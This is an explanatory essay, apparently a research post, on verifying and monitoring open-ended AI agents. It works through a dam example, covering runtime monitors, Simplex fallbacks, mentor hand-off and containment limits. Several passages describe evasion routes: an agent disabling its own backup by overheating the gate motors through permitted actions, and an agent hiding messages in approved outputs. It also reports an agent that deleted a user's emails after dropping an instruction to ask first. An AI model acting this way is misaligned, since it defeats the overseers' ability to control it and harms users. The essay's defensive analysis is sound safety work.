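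This bound defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data, not by what is true. The theorems don't settle whether such a reasoner would recognise the relevant hazards, which the paper calls "a separate, credible question". At the dam, an honest predictor that has never seen data about how farmers respond to messages could still underestimate their response. The paper also assumes that withholding a prediction is the safe choice, and notes that a system choosing actions would need a cautious default. Leaving the dam's gates alone would not always be a cautious default, because it can cause a flood.

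### Cautious about floods, rash about drought

What counts as cautious depends on the harm in question. Suppose the reservoir can hold 50 million cubic metres and now contains 30 million. The monthly inflow is somewhere between 8 and 12 million. An engineer worried about floods might put 12 million in the model to be safe. Releasing 14 million a month for half a year would then look safe, because the model would predict 18 million remaining at the end. If the real inflow is 8 million, the reservoir runs dry after five months.

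The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2019 guide to accident analysis, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, defines conservative values by their unfavourable effect on a specific acceptance criterion. One set of conservative values may not give conservative results for every criterion, so the guide recommends selecting them separately for each type of accident and each criterion.

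The guide also warns that cautious assumptions may cancel each other out, or stop being cautious partway through an accident. Both can happen at the dam even if floods are the only concern. Suppose the agent's policy is to open the gates fully at level 7 and otherwise keep them closed. A model that overstates the spring rain predicts that the water will reach level 7 in May and that the gates will then lower it to level 4. With the real, lighter rain, the water stops at level 6 and the gates stay closed. When a storm arrives in June, the real reservoir has less room than the modelled one, so the cautious assumption about rain leads the model to underestimate the flood.

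An interval model avoids this if it keeps the whole range of inflows. The sorting step puts the most harmful result first, so it favours high inflow for questions about floods and low inflow for questions about drought. It can also switch between them from one day to the next. But the engineers have to run it separately for each harm, which means someone has to think of each harm first. If they simplify the model by fixing the inflow at one cautious value, the certificate covers only the harm they had in mind.

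### When caution forbids too much

Ammann's example of a sound over-approximation in biology shows how caution can rule out useful options. Simulating an entire human body to find out whether a new virus is dangerous would be hopeless, but a virus has to get into a cell to infect someone. Ammann therefore suggests pairing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and modelling whether the pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. A virus that fails the check may still be harmless or even useful, and Ammann concedes that the test would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells.

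The test is sound only if checking pairs is enough. Herpes simplex, for example, uses several of its surface proteins together to enter cells. A broader test could flag any protein that binds to a human cell, but Ammann notes that this would also flag many useful drugs. Ammann would add a second stage, in which researchers look for an antibody against each flagged protein and block the protein only if they can't find one.

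Cautious over-estimates can compound. According to the Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases*, combining conservative inputs can easily produce a "ridiculously unrealistic" result without the analyst knowing. If a result is the product of five inputs and each is three times too high, the result is 243 times too high.

This is one reason why nuclear engineers have largely stopped using fully conservative models. The IAEA says they are now rarely used, except where knowledge and experiments are limited. Analysts instead use the most realistic model available, either with cautious inputs or with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty. The statistical approach takes into account that the inputs are very unlikely to all be at their worst at once. That reasoning is weaker for an agent, which might bring about the bad combination itself while looking for a plan that scores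 well. The statistical approach also brings back the need for accurate probabilities.

Some critics doubt that useful sound models of complicated systems are possible. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the gatekeeper proposal, called the claim "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. Interval models already work for many small engineered systems, but that doesn't show whether they could work for a populated river basin.

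Wide ranges do much less damage if the agent can observe and correct. Under a fixed schedule of releases, a monthly inflow of 8 to 12 million cubic metres widens the gap between the highest and lowest possible water volumes by 4 million every month. After 13 months the gap is 52 million, more than the reservoir holds, so nobody could show that any fixed schedule avoids both flood and drought. If the agent instead measures the volume each month and releases 12 million when it is above 40 million, 8 million when it is below 10 million, and 10 million otherwise, the volume stays between 8 and 42 million indefinitely. The agent needs no forecast to guarantee this, only the range of inflows and working gates. The rule works because the volume changes slowly enough for the agent to respond. It could not respond in time to a sudden overflow, or to a message that had already persuaded the farmers.

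An agent can also hand over control instead of refusing to act. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design a learner that earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes a very large loss is possible. Once it expects high rewards, it avoids anything new that might lead to that loss. If its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. The mentor also takes over at random moments, less and less often, so the learner can find out what works.

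The paper proves that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. It also proves that the agent's own choices will not trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event until a mentor has triggered one. As with the committee of theories, the proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers. At the dam, the agent could learn to combine the operators' methods better than they do, but it would not fully open the gates at level 3 until one of them had done so.

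## Can an agent be kept to questions its checking model can answer?

A learner restricts itself if it won't fully open the gates at level 3 until an operator has done so. Engineers can also restrict an agent from outside, so that it can only raise questions for which they have evidence. They then don't have to widen the checking model.

### Four restrictions and what they assume

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of permitted actions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and may only add proven facts to a library. Engineers know how the prover will treat the agent's proofs, even if the proofs themselves are surprising. At the dam, software could pass on the agent's commands for the four gate settings and block everything else, including a message to the farmers. Such a list assumes that the model covers the effects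 of the permitted actions, however often and in whatever order the agent takes them. The dam's model doesn't cover all the effects of the gate settings. Swinging the gates back and forth for a week overheats the motors, and making small releases throughout the spring changes what the farmers plant.

A specification can also require the system to stay where engineers know the model holds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for models based on physics. Physical theories are extremely accurate in certain domains, so engineers can trust a proof based on them if it also shows that the system never leaves those domains. Engineers can use the model itself to show this, even though it fails outside those domains, because a system that starts inside can leave only by a step that begins inside, where the model is right. If the model rules out every such step, the real system stays inside too.

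For the reservoir, the engineers might trust the table only between levels 4 and 8 and require the water to stay there. The argument works only for limits on variables that the model contains. The engineers also trust the table only while the farmers' demand is usual, but the table doesn't include demand, so they can't use it to tell whether a policy will change it. The weather can also push the water out of range whatever the agent does. If this happens in one year out of 20, no policy can keep the water in range for a year with 99.9% probability, and the engineers need other protection for the bad years.

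A checker can also return no verdict. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that components report an "unknown" or degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that a doubtful answer isn't mistaken for a fact. The reservoir's verifier could return "unknown" for any combination of level and setting that the log rarely contains, such as full opening at level 3.

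But suppose the farmers have stopped irrigating and the agent proposes closed gates at level 6. The verifier finds hundreds of recorded days with this combination and gives a verdict, although the farmers were irrigating on all of them. To recognise that the question lies outside the validation domain, the verifier needs a model of the domain that includes demand, which can be simpler than a model that predicts demand. The engineers could measure the flow in the irrigation canals and have the verifier decline to answer whenever the flow is outside its past range, but they would first have to suspect that the flow matters.

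Finally, engineers can limit how long the agent operates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved the next period. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, their bound guarantees a 69% chance of no error over a year and a 99.3% chance over a week. Over 52 consecutive weeks, the guarantee falls back to 69%, so shorter periods alone don't make the year safer. The benefit comes from what the engineers learn at each renewal, such as the actual water level and whether last week's predictions were right. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one.

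Time limits also work only if each period ends in a safe state. If the verifier checks each week only for an overflow that week, it could approve every week of the spring releases that lead the farmers to change crops. Shutting down must also be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is on the road. Similarly, a dam left with its gates closed may flood.

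### How ModelPlex derives a monitor from a proof

During each period, the engineers need to notice if the model stops matching the river. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains why a proof alone can't show such a mismatch. Renaming a file that contains a safety proof for a bouncing ball to "car" does not make any car safer. A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and triggers a fallback when they differ.

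Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, show how to derive such a monitor from a verified model. Their main example is a water tank whose level $x$ must stay between 0 and a maximum $m$. A controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds and chooses a net flow $f$, which is positive when the tank is filling:

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{T}.$$

The level then changes at rate $f$ until the controller acts again. Within $T$ seconds it can rise by at most $fT$, which is no more than the room left in the tank, so the model's tank never overflows.

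A monitor that waited for the level to pass $m$ would react only after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex instead tests whether the model could have produced the latest change. It derives the test in four steps:

1. Take two consecutive readings. Call the level $x$ at the first and $x^+$ at the second, and let $f^+$ be the flow chosen in between and $t^+$ the time that passed.
2. Write a logical formula stating that at least one run of the model leads from the first reading to the second.
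3. Use a theorem prover to simplify the formula. It replaces the repeating control loop with a single cycle, the controller's choice with the limits on that choice, and the equation for the water with its solution.
4. Keep the conditions that the prover can't settle in advance because they depend on the readings.

For the tank, these conditions are simple arithmetic:

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{T}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad x,\,x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

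Suppose a tank's maximum level is 1, its current level is 0.6, and the controller acts every two seconds. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.2. If it chooses 0.1, the level two seconds later should be 0.8. If the sensor shows 0.9, the reading matches no run of the model, and a verified fail-safe action, such as draining the tank, takes over.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the water level starts within its limits and every pair of consecutive readings has passed the test, the level is within its limits now. This holds even if quantities that don't appear in the model, the test or the safety condition, such as the water's temperature, change freely. In Parker's terms, the monitor checks whether the model is adequate in this instance of use, so the engineers don't have to show that it would be adequate on every occasion of the same type.

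The theorem covers the present, but the engineers also need to know about the next few seconds, so a second monitor checks the controller's chosen flow before the valves move. A third checks whether that flow would still be safe if the real flow differed from the model's by up to a set limit. With a limit of 0.05, the highest safe flow from a level of 0.6 falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Mitsch and Platzer stress that someone has to supply this limit, because no controller can guarantee safety if the real system may differ from the model without limit.

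In the simulation, the controller chose an unsafe flow after 4 seconds, and the monitor checking its choices blocked it. After 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 began. The model monitor detected it at the next reading, two seconds later, and the fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing. A monitor that checked only the controller's choices would have missed the extra inflow. The recovery depended on the disturbance being small.

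### When the mismatch comes too late

The reservoir's table is harder to monitor than the tank because it gives many possible levels for the next morning, so a single reading rarely contradicts it. Suppose the table gives a 20% chance that the water rises a level overnight, but the farmers' new crops have raised the real chance to 30%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineers would need about 110 days of readings for an 80% chance of detecting the change. An envelope that allows only a certain range of levels can fail after a single reading outside that range, but widening the range makes this less likely.

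With rare events, the first mismatch may be the harm itself. If the model rules out an overflow but the real chance is 0.1% a day, every reading can match until the dam overflows. Some actions also can't be undone. If a message has persuaded the farmers to delay irrigation, the monitor may later detect the extra water, but the fallback can't restore the farmers' plans. Engineers therefore have to get evidence about irreversible actions in advance or keep those actions off the list.

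A monitor also depends on what the engineers measure. Zheng and colleagues note that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, so nobody can check them directly during operation. They also describe a system whose perception component misses a pedestrian, so all the later reasoning may be formally correct but fail to account for that pedestrian. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can observe only partially. At the dam, this could help with a noisy water gauge, but not with motor temperature if the model doesn't include it.

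### Staying where a simple controller can recover

A fallback must start while it can still work, and the Simplex architecture is built around this requirement. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller can be as simple as a fixed roll and pull, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives as the backup in a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground.

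The advanced controller doesn't have to be safe on its own, as long as it keeps the system where the simple one could still recover. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which neither controller needs a safety proof. At each step, the advanced controller proposes an action and the backup controller drafts a plan that begins with it. A decision module checks that the system would stay safe under every disturbance the model allows, both during the plan and if its last action continued forever. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first action. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed.

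Suppose the reservoir holds 50 million cubic metres and at most 4 million flow in per day. The gates can close at once but open slowly, so the daily release can increase by only 1 million a day. The backup plan is to increase the release as fast as possible to 4 million and keep it there. If the agent keeps the gates closed today, the reservoir could gain 4 million cubic metres today and then 3, 2 and 1 million on the following days, before the release matches the inflow. The decision module can therefore allow another day with closed gates only if the reservoir holds 40 million or less. All amounts in this trace are in millions of cubic metres:

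| Day | Volume | Agent's proposal | Highest possible volume under the plan | Decision | Actual inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Keep gates closed | 46 | Approve | 3 |
| 2 | 39 | Keep gates closed | 49 | Approve | 2 |
| 3 | 41 | Keep gates closed | 51 | Reject, release 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 44 | Close gates | 54 | Reject, release 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 43 | Keep releasing 2 | 46 | Approve | |

On day 3 the reservoir is in no danger of overflowing by the next morning, so a module that looked only one day ahead would let the agent keep the gates closed until the reservoir held 46 million. Another day of heavy inflow would then fill it, and up to 6 million could spill over while the gates opened. On day 5 the agent gets control back because its proposal again leaves a way to recover.

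Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a safe stored plan and the decision module accepts only safe plans, nothing either controller does can make the system unsafe. They also prove that an agent keeps full control if its proposals always leave a way to recover, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module always accepts that plan. In one simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two collided when neural networks alone flew them, but all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart with the architecture in place.

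These proofs assume an accurate model of how the system responds, which Mehmood and colleagues consider reasonable because conventional control theory requires one too. The dam's engineers need a much smaller model than the full table, covering only how fast the gates open and the highest possible inflow before the farmers take any water.

The agent and the backup controller use the same gates. If the agent swings them back and forth for a week, each proposal may pass the check on volume, but the motors could overheat and fail just as the backup plan has to open the gates. The agent would then have disabled its own fallback using only permitted actions, through a variable that the decision module doesn't track. A separate emergency gate that the agent can't operate would remove this shared cause of failure without requiring a better model of the motors.

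A recovery plan that is cautious about floods can cause a drought, since releasing 4 million cubic metres a day indefinitely would empty the reservoir. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in driving systems, where safety filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its later goals within its remaining budget. The dam would need a comparable check for drought.

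The agent's freedom depends on how good the backup is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes switching mobile robots between several backup controllers as conditions change, to widen the range in which the advanced controller may operate. At the dam, if the gates could open fully and immediately, the agent could keep them closed for another day at any volume up to 46 million, instead of 40 million. Faster gates might therefore give the agent more freedom than a better forecast would.

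### Models and certificates that adapt

Fixed restrictions become outdated as the world changes, so researchers have looked for ways to update the model and its certificate during operation. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a post from the University of York, distinguishes predicting the world from justifying confidence in a system's safety. For example, engineers may have validated a self-driving car for good visibility and reliable sensors. On the road, the car has to keep checking that these conditions hold and work out how any change affects safety. Zou observes that world models often leave out these operating limits, and proposes causal world models that support reasoning about them.

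The delivery robot and its uncertified shortcut come from Delgrange's agenda for renewing certificates during learning, which also describes how such updates might work. In safe policy improvement, an existing method, a learner keeps every model consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the change is an improvement under all of them. Delgrange wants to extend this to learners that use neural networks. Local estimates of the model's error would determine how far ahead the agent may plan. When the agent meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a revised model as a program, and a verifier would check it and return any counterexamples.

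This could expand the permitted domain with less work for engineers, but much of it remains a proposal. As with the committee of theories, every model in the set may leave out the farmers. The agent may also have to explore a new situation to gather the observations needed for a revised model, which is riskier in a river valley than in an empty warehouse corridor.

Zheng and colleagues propose separating what a learned controller can do from what it is allowed to do. The controller may propose any action, but it may act only while the conditions for trusting it hold. As uncertainty grows, the system first tightens the controller's limits, then blocks individual actions, and finally hands control to a safe controller. Tests can help engineers set thresholds for intervening, but Zheng and colleagues warn that such thresholds are not formal guarantees. A threshold based on tests of an agent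 may also be wrong for policies the agent adopts later.

### How much useful work fits within the limits

Restrictions make an agent easier to certify partly by making it less open-ended. If the log supports only two gate settings at each of the ten levels, only 1,024 of more than a million deterministic policies remain. The agent will soon run out of new ones, and the engineers may have excluded the policy that would have saved the most water.

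Simplex avoids much of this loss because it restricts where the agent may take the system but lets it choose how to operate within that region. At the dam, the agent could use weather forecasts, follow a schedule nobody had thought of, or change its policy every day. The engineers wouldn't have to understand its reasons as long as each proposal left a safe way to recover. They could even permit full opening at level 3 with no earlier case on record, if they could show from a sound limit on the flow through the gates that the water downstream would stay within safe bounds.

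Ammann makes a similar case for short-term guarantees. The verifier only has to check that the system will remain recoverable over the next few steps, which is much easier than checking everything the agent might do in a year. Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when the real ball deviates from its simulated path and switch to a backup controller.

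Table tennis leaves plenty of room for correction because a missed ball does no harm. Reservoirs, power grids and supply chains can also suit this approach when people can measure the dangerous quantities and those quantities change slowly enough for a fallback to work. But an agent restricted to operating a reservoir's gates can't persuade farmers to irrigate at a better time, even if that would save more water than any gate schedule. It could suggest the idea to the engineers, who could discuss it with the farmers and run a trial before deciding whether to add it to the permitted actions.

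## Do any arguments show that no fixed purpose suffices?

Engineers must decide in advance what an agent's checking model is for, however tightly they restrict the agent. Several arguments from different fields suggest that any purpose they choose will be too narrow. If one of these arguments is right, stating the purpose better won't help.

### Growing surprise

An agent is open-ended if its outputs keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, although an observer who keeps watching can learn from them. This seems to rule out a lasting certificate:

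1. Whenever someone freezes a model, an open-ended agent will later produce outputs that the model predicts less well.
2. Engineers freeze the checking model when they certify it.
3. A model that predicts the agent less well also judges its safety less well.
4. The checking model will therefore give wrong verdicts in the end.

The argument is weakest where it moves from predicting the agent to judging its safety. Hughes and colleagues define novelty by the observer's error in predicting the outputs themselves. A gatekeeper only has to predict what each output would do, not which output comes next, because the agent submits each one for approval. The dam's engineers can know the most water that any schedule can release without knowing which schedule the agent will propose.

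A growing error may also stay small. Suppose the model's expected error about an output $k$ steps after the freeze is

$$1\% \times \left(1-\frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The error is 0.5% after one step and 0.9% after nine, and it never reaches 1%. The agent still meets both conditions of the definition forever, because later outputs are always harder to predict, and the later an observer freezes their model, the better they predict.

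The definition lets observers choose how to measure error, as long as they choose before they know anything about the system, so engineers could measure the error in predicted harm. If an agent is open-ended by that measure, a frozen model gets worse at judging safety. But surprising schedules don't by themselves imply that the model gets worse at this. Even Sheth and colleagues, who argue that open-ended agents are dangerous, say that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that an agent's alignment with human values will fail over time.

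One of their examples shows that people can sometimes limit harm they can't predict. An OpenClaw agent ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting its user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Few people would have foreseen this, but setting the email account to block deletions by the agent would have prevented the damage.

The argument is stronger when the harm depends on what an output means. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that produces scientific discoveries, some of which could help people make dangerous biological agents. A checker has to understand a discovery to judge it, which may not be possible when the discovery is too new to predict.

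### Events a model can't express

A second argument starts from the fact that a model assigns probabilities only to events it can represent. Every model people can write leaves something out, and an open-ended agent may act through what is missing. The model's total risk then excludes the risk from that route, and no calculation with the model can show how large that risk is.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in his 1954 theory of rational choice. In principle, his decision-makers consider every possible state of the world in every relevant detail. Nobody can do this, so they work with "small worlds" that lump many states together. The dam's table is a small world because its "level 6" covers days with and without irrigation. Savage couldn't give a general rule for when a small world is good enough, and suspected it was a matter of judgement and experience.

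Economists have since tried to model people who know that they may be missing something. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) describe a state of the world by listing the consequence that each available action would have. With two medicines that can each succeed or fail, there are four states. Karni and Vierø then add a third consequence, "none of the above", which could be an unknown side effect. This gives nine states, five of which include the unknown consequence.

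The dam has four gate settings, and each either leads to an overflow or doesn't, so there are 16 possible states. Adding "none of the above" as a third possible outcome raises the total to 81 states, 65 of which include that outcome for at least one setting. If the agent also gains a fifth action, such as sending a message, each of the 81 states splits into three, which makes 243.

This way of counting distinguishes giving a listed state the wrong probability from leaving out an action. Suppose the agent's spring releases lead farmers to change crops, and closed gates then cause an overflow. The state "closed gates lead to an overflow" is already on the list, whatever the cause, so the engineers have only given it the wrong probability. But they can't express the effect of a message until they add sending one as an action. Karni and Vierø's catch-all covers unknown consequences, but they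 leave anticipating new actions to future work.

A catch-all is useful to a verifier only if someone gives it a probability. Karni and Vierø use people's choices to infer how likely those people think an unknown consequence is, and whether they fear or welcome it. These inferences can explain a person's decisions, but a safety certificate needs a probability that others can check.

Suppose the agent's plan has a known risk of 0.06% a year and the limit is 0.1%. If the verifier counts every unknown consequence as harm, it can approve the plan only if the catch-all for unknown consequences has a probability of at most 0.04% a year. Ten years without a surprise would rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above 26% a year. Ruling out anything above 0.04% would take about 7,500 years without one. The verifier rejects every plan if the engineers guess that the catch-all's probability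 is 1%, but approves this one if they guess 0.01%.

Experience doesn't always shrink the catch-all either. Karni and Vierø note that each new region explorers found left less of the Earth to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions. In their earlier theory, presented in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the probabilities of the old possibilities keep their proportions to one another when a new possibility appears. For example, if an overflow had a probability of 1% and a water shortage 4%, and a newly discovered outcome takes 10% of the total, the old figures become 0.9% and 3.6%. Keeping the proportions would be a mistake if the discovery changed how likely the old possibilities were relative to one another. Learning that farmers may stop irrigating, for instance, should make an overflow more likely compared with a shortage.

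The argument shows that a model can't be used to prove its own completeness, but the missing parts may be unable to change the verdict. For example, a reservoir can't overflow without water, so engineers who know the maximum amount that could reach it don't have to list every possible cause of the inflow.

### Verdicts that change what they predict

Announcing a correct verdict can also make it wrong, because people and agents respond to it, and whether it is right depends on what they do. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from similar reasoning that economic forecasting was impossible.

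Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a public prediction can still come true, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year. Let $p$ be the published risk of an overflow, and let $R(p)$ be the real risk once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

$$p = R(p).$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. It is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the real risk up the side, both from 0% to 100%. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the two are equal. The curve for $R$ starts on the left edge, where no point is below the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where no point is above it. If the curve has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true.

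Suppose farmers take more water when they hear that an overflow is likely, so that publishing a forecast of $p$ lowers the real risk to $R(p) = 9\% - p/2$, with a minimum of zero. If the engineers keep their forecast secret, 9% is correct. If they publish 9%, the real risk falls to 4.5% and the forecast is wrong. If they publish 6%, the real risk is 6% and the forecast is correct.

The proof doesn't cover a curve that jumps, as it may when people hear only "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose the risk limit is 5%. If the engineers declare a plan safe, the farmers relax and the risk is 8%. If they declare it unsafe, the farmers take extra water and the risk of carrying it out would be 2%, so either declaration would be false. But a gatekeeper can avoid a dangerous mistake, because only its approvals have to be right. The risk would be 8% if it approved the plan and everyone knew, so it rejects the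 plan, which may be overcautious but doesn't cause a flood.

Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, finding it may be hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters must know $R$, including how far people will believe them, and may never learn it. In Palacio-Vera's own model, forecasters don't need to know how far people will believe them if enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect others to take. Forecasters can then make a correct public prediction whenever they could make a correct private one.

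Other results are also mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses more recent definitions of accuracy to prove that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

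A reward for accuracy can even favour a false forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen when exactly one forecast would come true, because a predictor may score better by making events easier to predict. The table applies this to the dam. The penalty is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an overflow counts as 1 and no overflow as 0. In the last two rows, warnings keep the dam's staff away, so that $R(p) = 3\% + p/2$:

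| Effect of a warning | Forecast | Real risk | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk | 6% | 6% | 0.056 |
| Lowers the risk | 17% | 0.5% | 0.032 |
| Raises the risk | 6% | 6% | 0.056 |
| Raises the risk | 0% | 3% | 0.030 |

A model trained to minimise this penalty would exaggerate the danger in the first case and deny it in the second. Engineers therefore can't rely on rewards for accuracy to produce honest verdicts, and have to model how people react to them. This makes the engineers' job harder, but it doesn't show that no fixed model would suffice.

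### Programs no checker can judge

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply similar reasoning to harm:

1. No procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s.
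2. Anyone can take a harmless program and add an instruction to harm people once it stops. The combined program does harm exactly when the original one stops.
3. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.
4. A superintelligent machine could run any program.
5. So no procedure can always tell whether such a machine will do harm.

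The proof is sound, but the paper's definition of containment requires more than safety. It requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. The gatekeeper of Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't have to meet the second requirement, since it may refuse anything it can't prove safe. The theorem does imply that any checker that always reaches a decision and never approves a harmful program must also refuse some harmless ones.

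A time limit also removes the impossibility. A checker can find out whether a program gives a harmful instruction within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. The dam's verifier does something similar when it applies its rule for 365 days. Even without a time limit, a program with a finite memory and fixed input must stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker could in principle settle the question. In practice this could take far too long. A memory of only 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

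The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a further objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers check particular programs, which they can design to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

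Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs and dismissed them. They think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change will need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. The theorem doesn't support this claim about what makes AI useful. CSER replies that the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary, but concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

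At the dam, the verifier analyses only the gate settings the agent proposes, not the agent's program. The difficulty would return if the agent's outputs were programs for other people to run. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that an approximate checker could work with a small error rate, and a certificate that allows one overflow in a thousand years already tolerates some error. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, which is more than a certificate with a risk limit guarantees.

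### Events nobody has listed

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, wrote, "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", in a comment on a post about designing cars that don't cause accidents. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the remark among critiques of the gatekeeper proposal. Dietterich reasoned that a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Spelled out, the argument is that an open world will produce events the model doesn't cover, and a system is provably safe only if it recognises all of them, which no system can do.

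The last claim may be too strong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes getting machine-learning systems to recognize the limits of their knowledge as an open research problem. But even if perfect recognition is impossible, safety doesn't always depend on it. Many dams have a spillway without gates, a low section where water flows out by itself before it can run over the rest of the dam. It works the same way whether the extra water comes from a storm, from farmers who have stopped irrigating or from a cause nobody anticipated.

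A large enough flood would overwhelm the dam even with the spillway, so any proof that the dam is safe has to assume a maximum flow. Ammann, replying to Dietterich, also gives up on proving safety in general. Ammann proposes that engineers specify which states to avoid in a particular setting, and keep the system in states from which a backup controller can recover.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends watching for anomalies and near misses after deployment, and treats safety as continual redesign. This suggests that engineers will have to revise a fixed purpose, but it may still be useful until they do.

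Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a more practical argument. A proof applies to a mathematical description, so proving something about an AI system in the physical world requires a good model and detailed data about starting conditions. For the most serious threats, engineers would have to model human bodies and minds, and Dickson expects neither the models nor the data to be available soon. In his example of the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers verified that the software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely.

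Ammann replies that a model doesn't need exact starting conditions if it allows for a range of them. Guarantees also come in different strengths. Engineers might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate approaches a correct bound as the computer runs for longer. Dickson's argument is therefore about what engineers can achieve in the near term. AI systems have become much better at proofs since then, but engineers can't use a better theorem prover to find out how farmers will react. Dickson expected the progress in proofs and thought modelling would be the harder part.

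Ammann also discusses agents that hide messages in outputs that pass every check. At the dam, a month of gate settings could carry 60 bits, enough to spell out a 12-letter word to someone watching the river. Ammann proposes accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct. The agent can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Engineers could fix this rule in advance without guessing what message the agent might hide. The rule wouldn't protect them if the only correct schedule had a harmful effect that the model left out.

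### Unproven safety and certain failure

The arguments about missing variables and open worlds support the claim that, whatever purpose the engineers write down, they can't prove without assumptions about the world that a model adequate for it will keep an open-ended agent safe. That doesn't mean every fixed purpose will fail. An agent might run the dam for 50 years without causing a flood, even though nobody could have proved in advance that it would.

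An argument that failure is certain would also have to show that the chance of failure doesn't shrink too quickly over time. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance in its first month of finding a harmful route that the stated purpose doesn't cover. If the chance stays at 1% a month, the agent has an 11% chance of finding one within a year, a 70% chance within ten years, and will almost certainly find one eventually. If the chance halves every month because the agent is running out of new things to try, the total never reaches 2%, however long the agent runs. None of the five arguments shows which case is closer to the truth for a particular agent.
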